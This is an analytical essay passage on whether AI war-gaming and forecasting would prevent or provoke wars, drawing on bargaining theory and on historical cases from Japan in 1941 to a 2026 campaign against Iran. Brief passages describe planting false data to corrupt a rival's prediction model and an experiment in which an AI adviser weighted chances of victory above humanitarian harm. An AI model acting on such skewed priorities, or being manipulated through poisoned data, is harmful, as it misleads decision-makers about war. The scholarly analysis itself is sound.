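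The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known version of this argument. He wrote that when a crisis ends in war, it is usually because the two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" (quoted in Slantchev and Tarar, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, 2011). Political scientists call this mutual optimism, although it doesn't require both sides to think they will probably win. The chances of victory the two sides give themselves only have to add up to more than 1 (Fey and Ramsay, *Mutual Optimism and War*, 2007).

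### How much disagreement can peace survive?

Suppose again that everything in dispute between A and B is worth 1 and that war costs each side 0.15. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.80, while B puts A's chance at 0.30. A demands at least 0.65 and B offers at most 0.45, so no division satisfies both. If both put A's chance at 0.55, they would both accept any share for A from 0.40 to 0.70 instead of fighting.

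If p_A and p_B are the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are their costs of war, a settlement is possible when

p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B.

The limit has the same form as the one on first-strike advantage. In this example, the estimates differ by 0.50 and the combined costs are 0.30, so the governments don't have to agree completely, and correcting one side's estimate is enough.

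| Who moves to 0.55 | Least A will accept | Most B will offer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A side that corrects its error alone gets a worse deal. If only A does so, it has to settle for 0.45 or less, and if only B does, it has to give A at least 0.65. Each government therefore has a reason to appear more confident than it is and leave the correction to the other.

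The shared estimate doesn't have to be right. If both sides wrongly put A's chance of winning at 0.75, giving A any share from 0.60 to 0.90 still prevents a war, though on terms too generous to A. Expected losses matter too. If each side expects to lose only 0.05 by fighting, their estimates can differ by no more than 0.10 if they are to settle. A simulation that narrowed the disagreement from 0.50 to 0.20 but also led both sides to expect losses this small would still not make a settlement possible.

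### Can rational governments both be optimistic?

Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism alone can't lead rational governments to war. They imagine Alice and Bob each rolling a die and seeing only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each player pays a small fee. With a 4, Alice is more likely to win than lose against a random roll. But Bob won't agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, she can at best tie. Bob reasons the same way, so neither plays a 4. A player with a 5 then refuses too, because an opponent who agrees must have a 5 or a 6. Only players with sixes are left, and they would tie and each pay the fee, so they refuse as well.

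A government whose enemy is willing to fight should likewise suspect that the enemy knows something the government doesn't. The proof assumes that war requires both sides to stand firm, so either can prevent it by choosing a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar object that this assumption lets one government impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight.

They show how mutual optimism can cause a war without that assumption. Suppose A holds almost none of what is in dispute. It is either strong, with a 0.80 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.30 chance, and only A knows which. B can offer 0.65, which A would accept in either case, or 0.15, which A would accept only if weak. B does better with the low offer when it puts the chance that A is strong below

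k = (p_strong − p_weak) / (p_strong − p_weak + c_A + c_B),

which here is 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 per cent. A rational B could therefore knowingly run a 60 per cent risk of war to get a better deal. If better intelligence narrowed A's possible chances to 0.60 and 0.50, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for better calculation, since it makes B less willing to gamble without making anyone more peaceful.

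Fey and Ramsay answer that once A rejects the low offer, B knows that A is strong, so B would want to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could always reopen talks, A could never carry out its threat, so B would have no reason to concede anything. The reply is especially convincing for a plan that depends on surprise, because A won't warn B that time is running out.

The reasoning in the dice game also fails if an enemy might be eager to fight for a reason other than expecting to win. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) argues that a government may attack because it expects to win or because it cares intensely about the issue, and its rival can't easily tell which. In July 1914, according to Debs, Russian officials doubted that they would win but preferred war anyway. Germany celebrated Russia's mobilisation because it seemed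 to justify German plans. A shared estimate of military strength would not have shown either side how much the other cared.

Fey and Ramsay later found that uncertainty about the odds can start wars even when both sides are pessimistic. In *Causes of War* (2024), Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power. AI that helped diplomats negotiate would therefore leave some risk of war unless it also reduced the difference in what the two sides know.

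### Would two governments' computers agree?

In theory, two rivals, A and B, could calculate the same chance of success, because the equilibrium value of a two-sided zero-sum game is the same whichever side calculates it. They would get the same result if they ran the same search on the same data and let both sides look for their best replies.

The two staffs would get very different results if each searched only for its own best plan. In the earlier example, the best-looking of 10,000 attack plans appeared to have about a 0.93 chance of success, far above its true chance. If B searched 10,000 defensive plans with the same spread of quality and error, the best-looking one would appear to have about a 0.93 chance of stopping A, so B would put A's chance of success at 0.07. The two governments would disagree by 0.86 despite using identical software, and that is almost three times the largest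 disagreement that still allows peace in this example.

Language models might bring officials' opinions closer together, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Two such models would probably give the same number of ships for a navy, and might make the same mistakes about how well it fights. Governments that share a mistake can still reach a settlement, but the mistake becomes dangerous if one government discovers it and keeps it secret, since only that government then changes its estimate. The models also have little evidence to converge on. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, argues that commercial AI succeeds where data are plentiful and institutions are stable, whereas wars are rare and chaotic.

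Each government would also add secret data. In Fey and Ramsay's example, everyone in the Second World War knew that Britain was an island, but only Germany knew the tactics and quality of its own units. AI adds to these secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that outsiders can't easily tell what algorithms a data centre is running.

The best evidence that shared information prevents wars comes from spy satellites. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, credits them with ending the shortage of intelligence that the superpowers faced early in the Cold War. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Pairs in which either state had reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to have high-casualty disputes, and the effect was strongest when both had them. According to their article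 for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the finding holds after allowing for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But states that can launch satellites differ from others in many ways, including nuclear arsenals, so satellites may not explain the whole difference.

Their explanation is that satellites watch openly. An attacker knows that the other side will probably see its forces gather, and it can't easily prevent this. A plan found by an AI search is more like a spy's secret, which is most useful in an attack.

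Gartzke and Early warned during Russia's build-up around Ukraine that exposing military preparations doesn't always prevent aggression, and Russia went on to invade. Satellites showed where its troops were, but not how badly they would perform.

Governments would also try to defeat each other's predictions. A government that knew which public data its rival's model used could plant false figures in that data. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, an essay from a Stanford summer research project, argues that states want good deals as well as peace, so they have reason to create uncertainty when prediction improves. The essay suggests that better prediction would make war less likely between a great power and a small one but change little between two great powers. It adds that governments might run rival national prediction services and trust only their own.

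*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, mentions a more ambitious proposal that nations let drones fight casualty-free battles to find out who would win a real war. The contest would test only the drones each side entered, and a state with a secret advantage would save it for the war. The survey also suggests that AI could broker peace treaties. A neutral program might take in both sides' secrets and release only the estimated odds of victory, but each government would gain by exaggerating its strength.

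### Showing a capability without losing it

In 1904, Japan might have lost its strength by proving it, a problem that is common in military competition. Green and Long (2017) suggest in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that before revealing a secret capability, a government should ask whether it has similar ones and how easily the enemy could counter the one it reveals.

The American ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s was worth hiding. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States took years to regain part of that ability. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. This disclosure was less risky because the interception was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist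 an expensive change of procedures.

A state can sometimes show what a capability does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020) suggests in *Article Review 145* that a navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain range without revealing the technical details. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that in long peacetime competitions, states signal a capability more readily when they may be able to duplicate it and doubt that the rival can respond.

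Few plans found by an AI search would pass those tests. A plan usually exploits one opponent's particular weakness, and an opponent who learns of it can often counter it by moving some troops. The discoveries that would most correct a rival's estimate are therefore likely to stay secret.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes an extreme case. If A secretly hacks the systems that control B's nuclear weapons, B may go on relying on a deterrent that no longer works. A might reasonably put its chance of winning at 0.80, while B might reasonably put A's chance at 0.30. The paper cites an alleged American programme of the 1980s, CANOPY WING, that included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computers to imitate commanders' voices. If B discovered the hacking, it might strike first, but it might also realise that it was weaker than it had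 thought and compromise.

Secrecy can distort a government's view of its own forces as well. Even in classified American wargames, many participants have no access to the most secret programmes, and organisers ask them to trust that these will work. One wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". An AI search would likewise underrate the government's forces if it left out the secret weapons, and might overrate them if it assumed the weapons would perform as promised. Holmes adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail in use.

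### Finding your own weaknesses first

A defender can also use the search to find starting conditions that favour the attacker, then change them. The US Navy has long done something similar without AI. A Pentagon memorandum of October 1968, reprinted by the Naval Submarine League, launched a programme to keep American missile submarines survivable as the Soviet submarine force grew and improved. The programme studied the submarines' potential vulnerabilities and ways to reduce them, and the resulting countermeasures are still classified.

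Whether AI war-gaming helps the attacker or the defender more depends largely on how quickly the defender can fix the weaknesses it finds. Suppose both sides find the same weakness on the same day, and the attacker needs six weeks to prepare. If the defender can fix the weakness within those six weeks, the attacker can no longer exploit it.

| Weakness | Time to repair | How long the attacker can use it |
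|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1 week | Never |
| Reserves in the wrong place | 3 weeks | Never |
| Radars that share one power line | 6 months | About 20 weeks |
| Noisy submarines | 10 years | Almost 10 years |

If AI helped both sides find weaknesses sooner, these windows would stay the same length, because finding a fault faster doesn't shorten the time it takes to fix it, for example by building a quieter submarine. If AI also cut the attacker's preparation to two days, even the software flaw would be open to attack for five days. The defender's main advantage is that it can start looking first. A five-month head start on the power line would leave the attacker no time to exploit it.

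If B fixes its northern radars secretly, A may still believe that an attack from the north would succeed 85 per cent of the time, and start a war it is no longer likely to win. Announcing the work in advance is also risky, because A might attack before the radars are fixed. The safest course is probably for B to finish the repair quietly and then let A see it.

An AI that can prove a defender is strong can also expose a weak one by staying silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games an informed AI leaves a defender worse off on average. Suppose an attacker gains 50 by attacking a weak defender and loses 100 by attacking a strong one. If it thinks the two equally likely, it expects to lose 25 and does not attack. But an AI that can verifiably reveal the defender's strength will do so whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker takes silence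 as a sign of weakness and attacks. The defender would do better if the AI could commit beforehand to revealing nothing, but that promise is hard to keep when the truth would deter an attack.

### A "reasonable prospect of success"

The just-war tradition, a body of ethical thought about when and how states may fight, also requires leaders to judge their chances of winning. Under its principle of "reasonable prospect of success," a state shouldn't wage a war it is unlikely to win, because the suffering would serve no purpose.

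Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, explains why AI might help with this judgement before arguing that it would probably do harm. Leaders have long overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated the costs of war, and have gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. An AI system could analyse far more data than leaders can and has no historical grievances.

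Renic replies that success has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean surviving as an independent state, recovering the land that Russia has taken since 2022, or retaking Crimea as well, and the odds of each differ. Equipment is easier to measure than will or luck. In Vietnam, American officials relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and treated enemy deaths as a measure of progress. In Libya in 2011, an AI would have correctly predicted a swift NATO victory, but that forecast would not have covered the country's political disintegration afterwards. Renic fears that false confidence in such systems would hide their limits and discourage leaders from asking what kind of peace they want.

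The Vietnam case shows that officials can make this mistake without AI, but it doesn't show that AI would make it worse. Planners could also ask an AI about the aftermath of a war like Libya's, though it would have much less evidence about that than about the air campaign. Renic's argument is strongest against a single percentage, because a government can mistake "90 per cent" for an answer to questions that the simulation never covered.

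One response would be to use the calculation only as a veto, so that poor odds would count against starting a war but good odds would not count in favour of it. Official studies that found nuclear war unwinnable produced this kind of negative result. A veto suits a government that is deciding whether to attack, but it could be disastrous for one under attack. Many experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022, and strictly applying a veto based on its prospects might have led it to surrender. In a 1983 letter on war and peace, the American Catholic bishops accepted that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be justified.

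An AI adviser might also apply the veto unevenly. In Chupilkin's experiment, the chance of victory and domestic support affected the model's willingness to intervene more than economic costs or humanitarian harm did. A similar adviser might object to a war that was unlikely to succeed but accept a winnable war that would do severe economic or humanitarian damage.

### When the benefit outweighs the danger

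Most disputes end without a war, so there are many more opportunities for a prediction of victory to start one than for a better estimate to prevent one. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 5 would lead to war because the sides' estimates conflict, and better calculation would prevent 3 of those wars. If predictions of easy victory, whether right or wrong, also started wars in 4 of the other 95 disputes, the total would rise from 5 to 6.

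Better calculation is most likely to prevent wars when leaders are overconfident about things both sides can check, such as the size of a fleet or the capacity of a railway. It also helps if the AI's search assumes the opponent will respond as well as it can. Defenders must be able to fix the weaknesses they find before an attacker can exploit them. Without these conditions, the search mainly gives each side secret findings and reasons to trust them.

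The balance of power must also be fairly stable, because even if both sides agree about the future, the one that expects to grow weaker may attack while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI were about to give it a decisive advantage. If they were very confident that it would gain this advantage and use it against them, its promises of restraint would be hard to believe. If they were unsure, such promises might reassure them enough to prevent an attack. A forecast that everyone trusted would remove that doubt, and the weaker side might then attack.

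## What have leaders done when calculations promised victory or warned of defeat?

In the summer of 1941, Japan's leaders heard a forecast that they would lose the war they were about to start. It came from a role-playing wargame at the Total War Research Institute, a government school in Tokyo whose thirty-odd students came from the ministries, the armed forces and private companies. The instructors supplied events, and the students, acting as a cabinet, used figures for oil, steel and shipping to work out what would follow.

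In the best-known account, a 1983 history by the journalist Naoki Inose, the students expected Japan to lose about 100,000 tons of merchant shipping a month and to build about half as much. They thought Japan could seize oil fields in South-East Asia but would run short of ships to carry the oil home. They predicted early victories, then a long war that the economy couldn't sustain, then a Soviet attack and defeat.

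They presented this in late August to the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and the war minister, Hideki Tojo. Inose recounts that Tojo called it a desk exercise, said that real wars depend on unexpected events, and pointed out that Japan hadn't expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. Tojo became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked American and British forces in December.

Tojo's reply was fair as a general point about models. A computed defeat is as open to doubt as a computed victory, but a leader can choose to raise the doubts only when the answer is unwelcome. Japan's leaders may also have learned little from the forecast. The economist Kuniaki Makino has argued that they already knew how much larger the American economy was and preferred a gamble to slow decline under an American oil embargo. Leaders who find peace unbearable will fight at poor odds, so a forecast can restrain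 them only if it shows odds worse than they will accept.

### A small first strike during the Berlin crisis

Twenty years later, an American official worked out how a war might go well. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to accept a German peace treaty that would change the status of West Berlin. If the Soviets blocked the road to the city, American plans called for ground troops to force it open. If that failed, the next step was SIOP-62, the US nuclear war plan. Launching the full force would kill an estimated 54 per cent of the Soviet population.

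Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working temporarily at the White House, doubted that any president would do this in response to the Soviets turning back three divisions. His White House memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (5 September 1961) sketched a much smaller attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States.

Kaysen used arithmetic to work out how many bombers the first raid would need. He counted 88 aiming points: 46 home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases where those bombers would stop on their way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. Attacks on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Some were close enough together for one aircraft to attack two, so 41 bombers would be enough. He raised the number to 55 to allow for a quarter of the aircraft dropping out on the way. Kaysen estimated that the raid would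 kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, probably not many more than 500,000, and thought it had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success".

Kaysen was unusually frank in the memorandum about what could go wrong. He called the one-quarter allowance "quite arbitrary" and noted that it assumed no losses to Soviet air defences. The Soviets might have more missile sites than the Americans knew of, their bombers might have moved, and their missile submarines might be at sea. The first wave also left out the medium-range missiles that threatened Western Europe. Kaysen accepted that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet force might survive and strike back. Even a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

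Kaysen hoped to avoid that by sparing Soviet cities, holding most of the American force in reserve and telling Khrushchev that the cities would be attacked next if he retaliated. Kaysen admitted that he could only speculate about whether Khrushchev would respond sensibly.

A rough calculation shows how demanding the plan was. The memorandum puts SIOP-62's average chance of exploding at least one weapon on a given aiming point at 87 per cent. At that rate, the raid would miss about 11 of its 88 aiming points. Even with a 99 per cent chance at each point, independent of the others, it would have only about a 41 per cent chance of hitting them all. Later waves could attack any points it missed, but by then the Soviets would know that a war had begun.

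Kaysen also observed that peace might no longer be possible, leaving a choice between this raid and SIOP-62. Compared with SIOP-62, a plan with a serious risk of killing millions of Americans could look moderate. The comparison is reasonable if a general nuclear war is about to start anyway. But having such a plan may make a leader quicker to decide that the war is unavoidable.

The memorandum also warns that once the United States had launched its bombers, officials might refuse to accept that the alarm was false, because they would know that recalled bombers needed about eight hours before they could take off again.

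According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary on 19 September. The same day, Taylor sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, questions that reflected Kennedy's concerns. He asked whether the plan could spare cities, or leave out China if China wasn't fighting, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and what a false alarm would do.

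On 20 September Kennedy met General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force. Power doubted the intelligence that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles, and advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. Kennedy made no recorded comment on that advice but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. The answer came a week later and was five to ten minutes for fuelled missiles with crews on alert, and up to three hours for unfuelled missiles on routine standby. Kaysen's raid allowed 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last, so its success could depend on how ready the Soviet missiles were when it began.

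General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied in October that SIOP-62 was far better than any earlier plan. Burr reads this reply as tacitly rejecting Kaysen's proposal and leaving Kennedy with no alternative to the massive attack. Khrushchev dropped the Berlin deadline on 17 October, and by then he and Kennedy were exchanging private letters.

Kennedy did use the military advantage behind Kaysen's calculation. On 21 October, with Kennedy's approval, the deputy secretary of defence gave a speech implying that American officials knew how few long-range missiles the Soviets had. He stressed how much American power would survive an attack, so the speech revealed the advantage but no plan to exploit it.

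It is hard to say whether Kaysen's raid would have worked. According to The American Prospect, an intelligence estimate later in 1961 put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles in place at four, which would have made the raid easier. But by Kaysen's figures, bombers carried more than three-quarters of the explosive power the Soviets could send, and the missile estimate doesn't show where those bombers would have been.

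### How the net evaluations changed

Kennedy had already seen a very different calculation by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret group under the National Security Council. From 1957 to 1963, the subcommittee estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) presents the summaries that the research group got the government to release.

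| Report | War studied | What the subcommittee concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million Americans die, but the balance of strength favours the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962 | 60 million Americans die within a year, and the Soviet Union suffers more |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in late 1963 | 48 to 71 million Americans die, with destruction almost too vast to assess |
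| 1962 | War that spreads from Vietnam in 1965, with either side striking first | The net balance favours the United States |
| 1963 | Wars in each year from 1964 to 1968, with either side striking first | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

Kennedy heard the 1961 briefing on 20 July, as the Berlin crisis was building. He said to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this briefing.

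Writers have disagreed about what the generals showed Kennedy. A 1994 article in The American Prospect argued, based on a note by Vice President Johnson's military aide, that they presented a plan for an American surprise attack in late 1963. In the note, Kennedy asks whether anyone has assessed the damage a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. The director of the CIA, answering a question about timing, says that an attack in the winter of 1962 would be less effective because it would involve too few missiles. The National Security Archive rejects the article's reading because the 1961 study dealt with a Soviet surprise attack and other offices wrote the war plans. The summary released since 1994 supports the Archive. Kennedy's question still shows that he wanted to know what striking first would achieve.

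The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) describes a series of simulated wars, one set for each July from 1964 to 1968. The analysts kept both sides' strategies, states of alert and targeting policies fixed, and changed the forces from year to year in line with intelligence forecasts. They assumed that the United States knew where at least 90 per cent of Soviet missile sites were. They also assumed that each side would wait for an explosion on its own territory before firing back, an assumption that favours the attacker.

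| Simulated war | Soviet weapons that reach the United States | Megatons | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Soviet Union strikes first | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| 1964, United States strikes first | 108 | 662 | 63 million |
| 1968, United States strikes first with hypothetical extra forces and defences | 106 | 950 | 51 million |

In the analysts' calculations for 1964, striking first cut the explosive power that reached the United States by about 74 per cent but cut American deaths by only 32 per cent. Once the largest cities are destroyed, each further bomb kills fewer people, so removing the later bombs saves relatively few. For the hypothetical 1968 case, the analysts assumed that the American attack would destroy all but 1 or 2 per cent of the missiles whose locations were known. They also added missile defences around 23 cities and blast shelters for 34 million people.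 Even so, 51 million Americans died in that case, with submarines delivering about 29 per cent of the explosive power.

After hearing these results on 12 September 1963, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that pre-emption no longer offered an advantage. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, thought this made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men controlled governments. But Rusk warned that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might push too far.

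The change between 1962 and 1963 was partly a change in how officials judged victory. In the simulated American first strike of 1964, about 140 million Soviet citizens die and the United States keeps the larger remaining force, so a planner who only compared the two sides could still have called it a win. In 1961 Kaysen had mocked this reasoning, by which a country that lost 30 per cent of its people while its enemy lost 60 per cent had "somehow or other" won. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to a similar view. He wrote in 1962 that relative military position after a nuclear war meant little when each side could destroy the other's civilisation, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. He had already rejected a full first-strike capability in 1961 because he considered it infeasible and likely to speed up the arms race.

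So the 1963 evaluation probably confirmed a caution that Kennedy and McNamara already felt. The American war plan still provided for a pre-emptive attack afterward, if Washington had warning that the Soviets were about to strike.

The subcommittee was disbanded after its final study, on a crisis in Western Europe, questioned how well NATO could defend Germany without nuclear weapons. James Goodby, who worked on the study, recalled that McNamara grew visibly angry during the briefing and the next day proposed abolishing the group. McNamara's stated reason was that other offices now did the same work better.

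### Soviet strength at 45 per cent

American officials used simulations to study a war that they might start, but the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built one called VRYAN to warn of an American attack. The fullest public description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the American government released in part in 2015.

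The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, that relations with the United States had become too complicated to assess without a computer. Its computer model began running in 1979 and held 40,000 weighted data elements, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The designers reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts believed had decided the Second World War.

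VRYAN reduced all this to one number, Soviet power as a percentage of the combined power of the United States.

| Soviet rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officers at first expected technical progress to improve the Soviet position, but the rating fell. The Politburo received monthly reports.

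Because the rating was a ratio, it could fall even if Soviet power stayed the same. If American power grew by a third, a rating of 60 would fall to 45. The rating also combined factors that matter in a long industrial war with factors that matter in a nuclear one, so a drop in currency reserves could, in principle, bring it closer to the danger line without making any Soviet missile easier to destroy.

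The model also couldn't show that the Americans wanted to attack. KGB analysts treated a low rating as a warning because they already believed that a United States with decisive superiority might be tempted to strike. American behaviour in 1961 gives that belief mixed support. The United States had an enormous lead and didn't attack, but a White House aide wrote a plan for doing so.

Other Soviet calculations also had errors. Warsaw Pact sources put the range of the Pershing II, an American missile that arrived in Europe in late 1983, at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

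It is unclear what would have happened below 40. According to one claim in the review, the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors have blacked out the source, so outsiders can't judge how reliable it was. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which apparently had no link to military operations. The Board couldn't establish how much the model influenced Soviet leaders, but it suspected that the model's air of scientific precision appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers.

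The Soviets did have weaknesses. None of their bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 per cent of their missile submarines were usually on patrol or on their way there. American simulations that imitated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime goals. That is still about 1,500 warheads, some fourteen times the number of weapons that killed 63 million Americans in the 1963 study. So although the force looked inadequate for Soviet war aims, it was probably more than enough to deter an attack.

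The dispute over the war scare is about whether Soviet leaders really feared such an attack. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. In two estimates the following year, American intelligence agencies said they strongly believed Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war, and dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board thought at least some leaders were really afraid. It relied partly on evidence the 1984 analysts didn't have, including reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer who had defected to Britain.

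The Board called its own account plausible but not final. It acknowledged two other explanations, that the Soviets hoped to slow the American arms build-up or that rival factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Able Archer brought the world nowhere near nuclear war.

Even if the fear was real, VRYAN may not have caused it. Soviet military intelligence was already warning in October 1980 that a new American directive prepared for a sudden strike, and the head of KGB foreign intelligence gave a similar warning in a secret speech that year. The model might have deepened this fear, or officials might have welcomed the model because it matched what they already believed. The Board's advice holds in both cases. It wanted analysts to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from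 wrongly rejecting it. An analyst who thinks a rival's fear is probably faked should still consider how the rival would interpret the next military exercise if the fear were real.

### The fleet that came back

Leaders can also change the calculation. In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, partly to test the concept of "rapid decisive operations". The exercise had about 13,500 participants, cost roughly $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. Its inputs included the two sides' forces, a Persian Gulf scenario and the decisions of human commanders.

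Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He expected the Americans to strike early, so he attacked first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers then restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

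Restarting was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part and stopping on the first day would have left the rest of the plan untested. Defenders of the decision have also argued that the simulation put the ships unrealistically close to shore. The rules imposed after the restart are harder to defend. Van Riper said the organisers told his side to switch on air-defence radars where American forces could destroy them, and barred it from firing on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command in protest. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, later acknowledged in its report that the limits on his side had become so tight that the outcome was scripted.

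Restrictions like these invalidate the worst-reply test for a decisive strategy. If the organisers forbid the reply that hurts a plan most, the plan scores higher even though it hasn't changed. A senior officer who saw only the final result of Millennium Challenge would have concluded that the American concept worked.

No decision for war depended on the exercise. In the short term, it let the organisers report success for ideas the military already favoured. If an automated search were restricted in a similar way, there would be no human opponent to resign in protest, and the restriction might be visible only in the search's settings.

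### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, with the American part of the campaign named Operation Epic Fury. The war is the closest we have so far to a test of what leaders do when they have modern AI, but most of the public evidence is about how it was fought, with little about the decision to start it.

The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which ran the operation, used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. The Washington Post said a targeting system from the software company Palantir used Claude to suggest and rank targets. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools helped his staff process huge amounts of data in seconds, and that people made the final decisions on what to shoot.

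The phrase "simulating battle scenarios" comes closest to describing a computed victory, but it leaves out key details, including which scenarios the staff ran, whether they ran them before the decision to attack, what the results were and who saw them.

News reports on the decision to go to war with Iran describe forecasts made by people. According to The New York Times, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued to President Trump at the White House in February that a war would succeed. American intelligence officials thought that killing Iran's leaders and crippling its military was achievable, but they didn't believe the prediction that the government would then fall. Trump decided to go ahead with the war.

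None of these accounts describes an AI forecast reaching the president before the attack. This is weak evidence that none did, because the relevant records are secret and less than a year old. Public information suggests that people made the decision based on human advice and that AI helped carry it out.

### Did the calculations change the decisions?

| Case | Answer | What leaders did | Likely role of the calculation |
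|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Defeat in a long war | Went to war | Failed to restrain |
| Kaysen's memorandum, 1961 | A fair chance of success, with grave risks | Asked questions, kept the old plan and negotiated | Little effect on the war plan |
| Net evaluations, 1961 and 1963 | Tens of millions dead, even after striking first | Treated nuclear war as a stalemate | Supported restraint |
| VRYAN, 1979 to 1984 | Growing danger of an American attack | Raised readiness and searched for signs of attack | May have deepened or justified fear |
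| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Heavy American losses at first | Restarted and restricted the opponent | Justified an existing concept |
| Epic Fury, 2026 | Not public | Attacked | Unknown for the decision, direct for targeting |

In these cases, the record does not show that any calculation caused a war that leaders would otherwise have avoided. Leaders' existing aims seem to have mattered more. Tojo and Kennedy both heard forecasts of disaster. Tojo found a reason to set his aside, while Kennedy, who was already looking for a way out of the Berlin crisis, took his seriously. No one can know what either would have decided without the briefing, so this comparison is only suggestive.

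The cases also don't include a leader who is undecided about war and receives a confident promise of victory with few losses, which is the situation that worries people most about AI. Kaysen's memorandum comes closest, but it included pages of doubts, and Kaysen could explain every number. Kennedy's hesitation is therefore poor evidence of how a president would respond to the same plan if a machine he trusted calculated a 93 per cent chance of success.

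Declassified cases are also a biased sample, because governments have more reason to hide a calculation that worked, or that still describes a usable plan, than one that nobody acted on. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the National Security Archive first asked for some of the net evaluation records in 1993 and had to file at least five appeals. The full reports are still mostly secret, as are parts of Kaysen's memorandum and of the VRYAN review.

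Selective release of secret calculations could greatly distort the historical record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 calculations drove a decision to use force and 90 did not. If governments release one in ten of the first group and half of the second, historians will see 1 case in which a calculation led to force and 45 in which it didn't, and would put the rate at about 2 per cent instead of 10. The bias could also run the other way, because when a leader stays at peace because of a calculation, there is no war to explain and few historians would think to ask for the file.

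## How do AI models and their human users behave in simulated crises?

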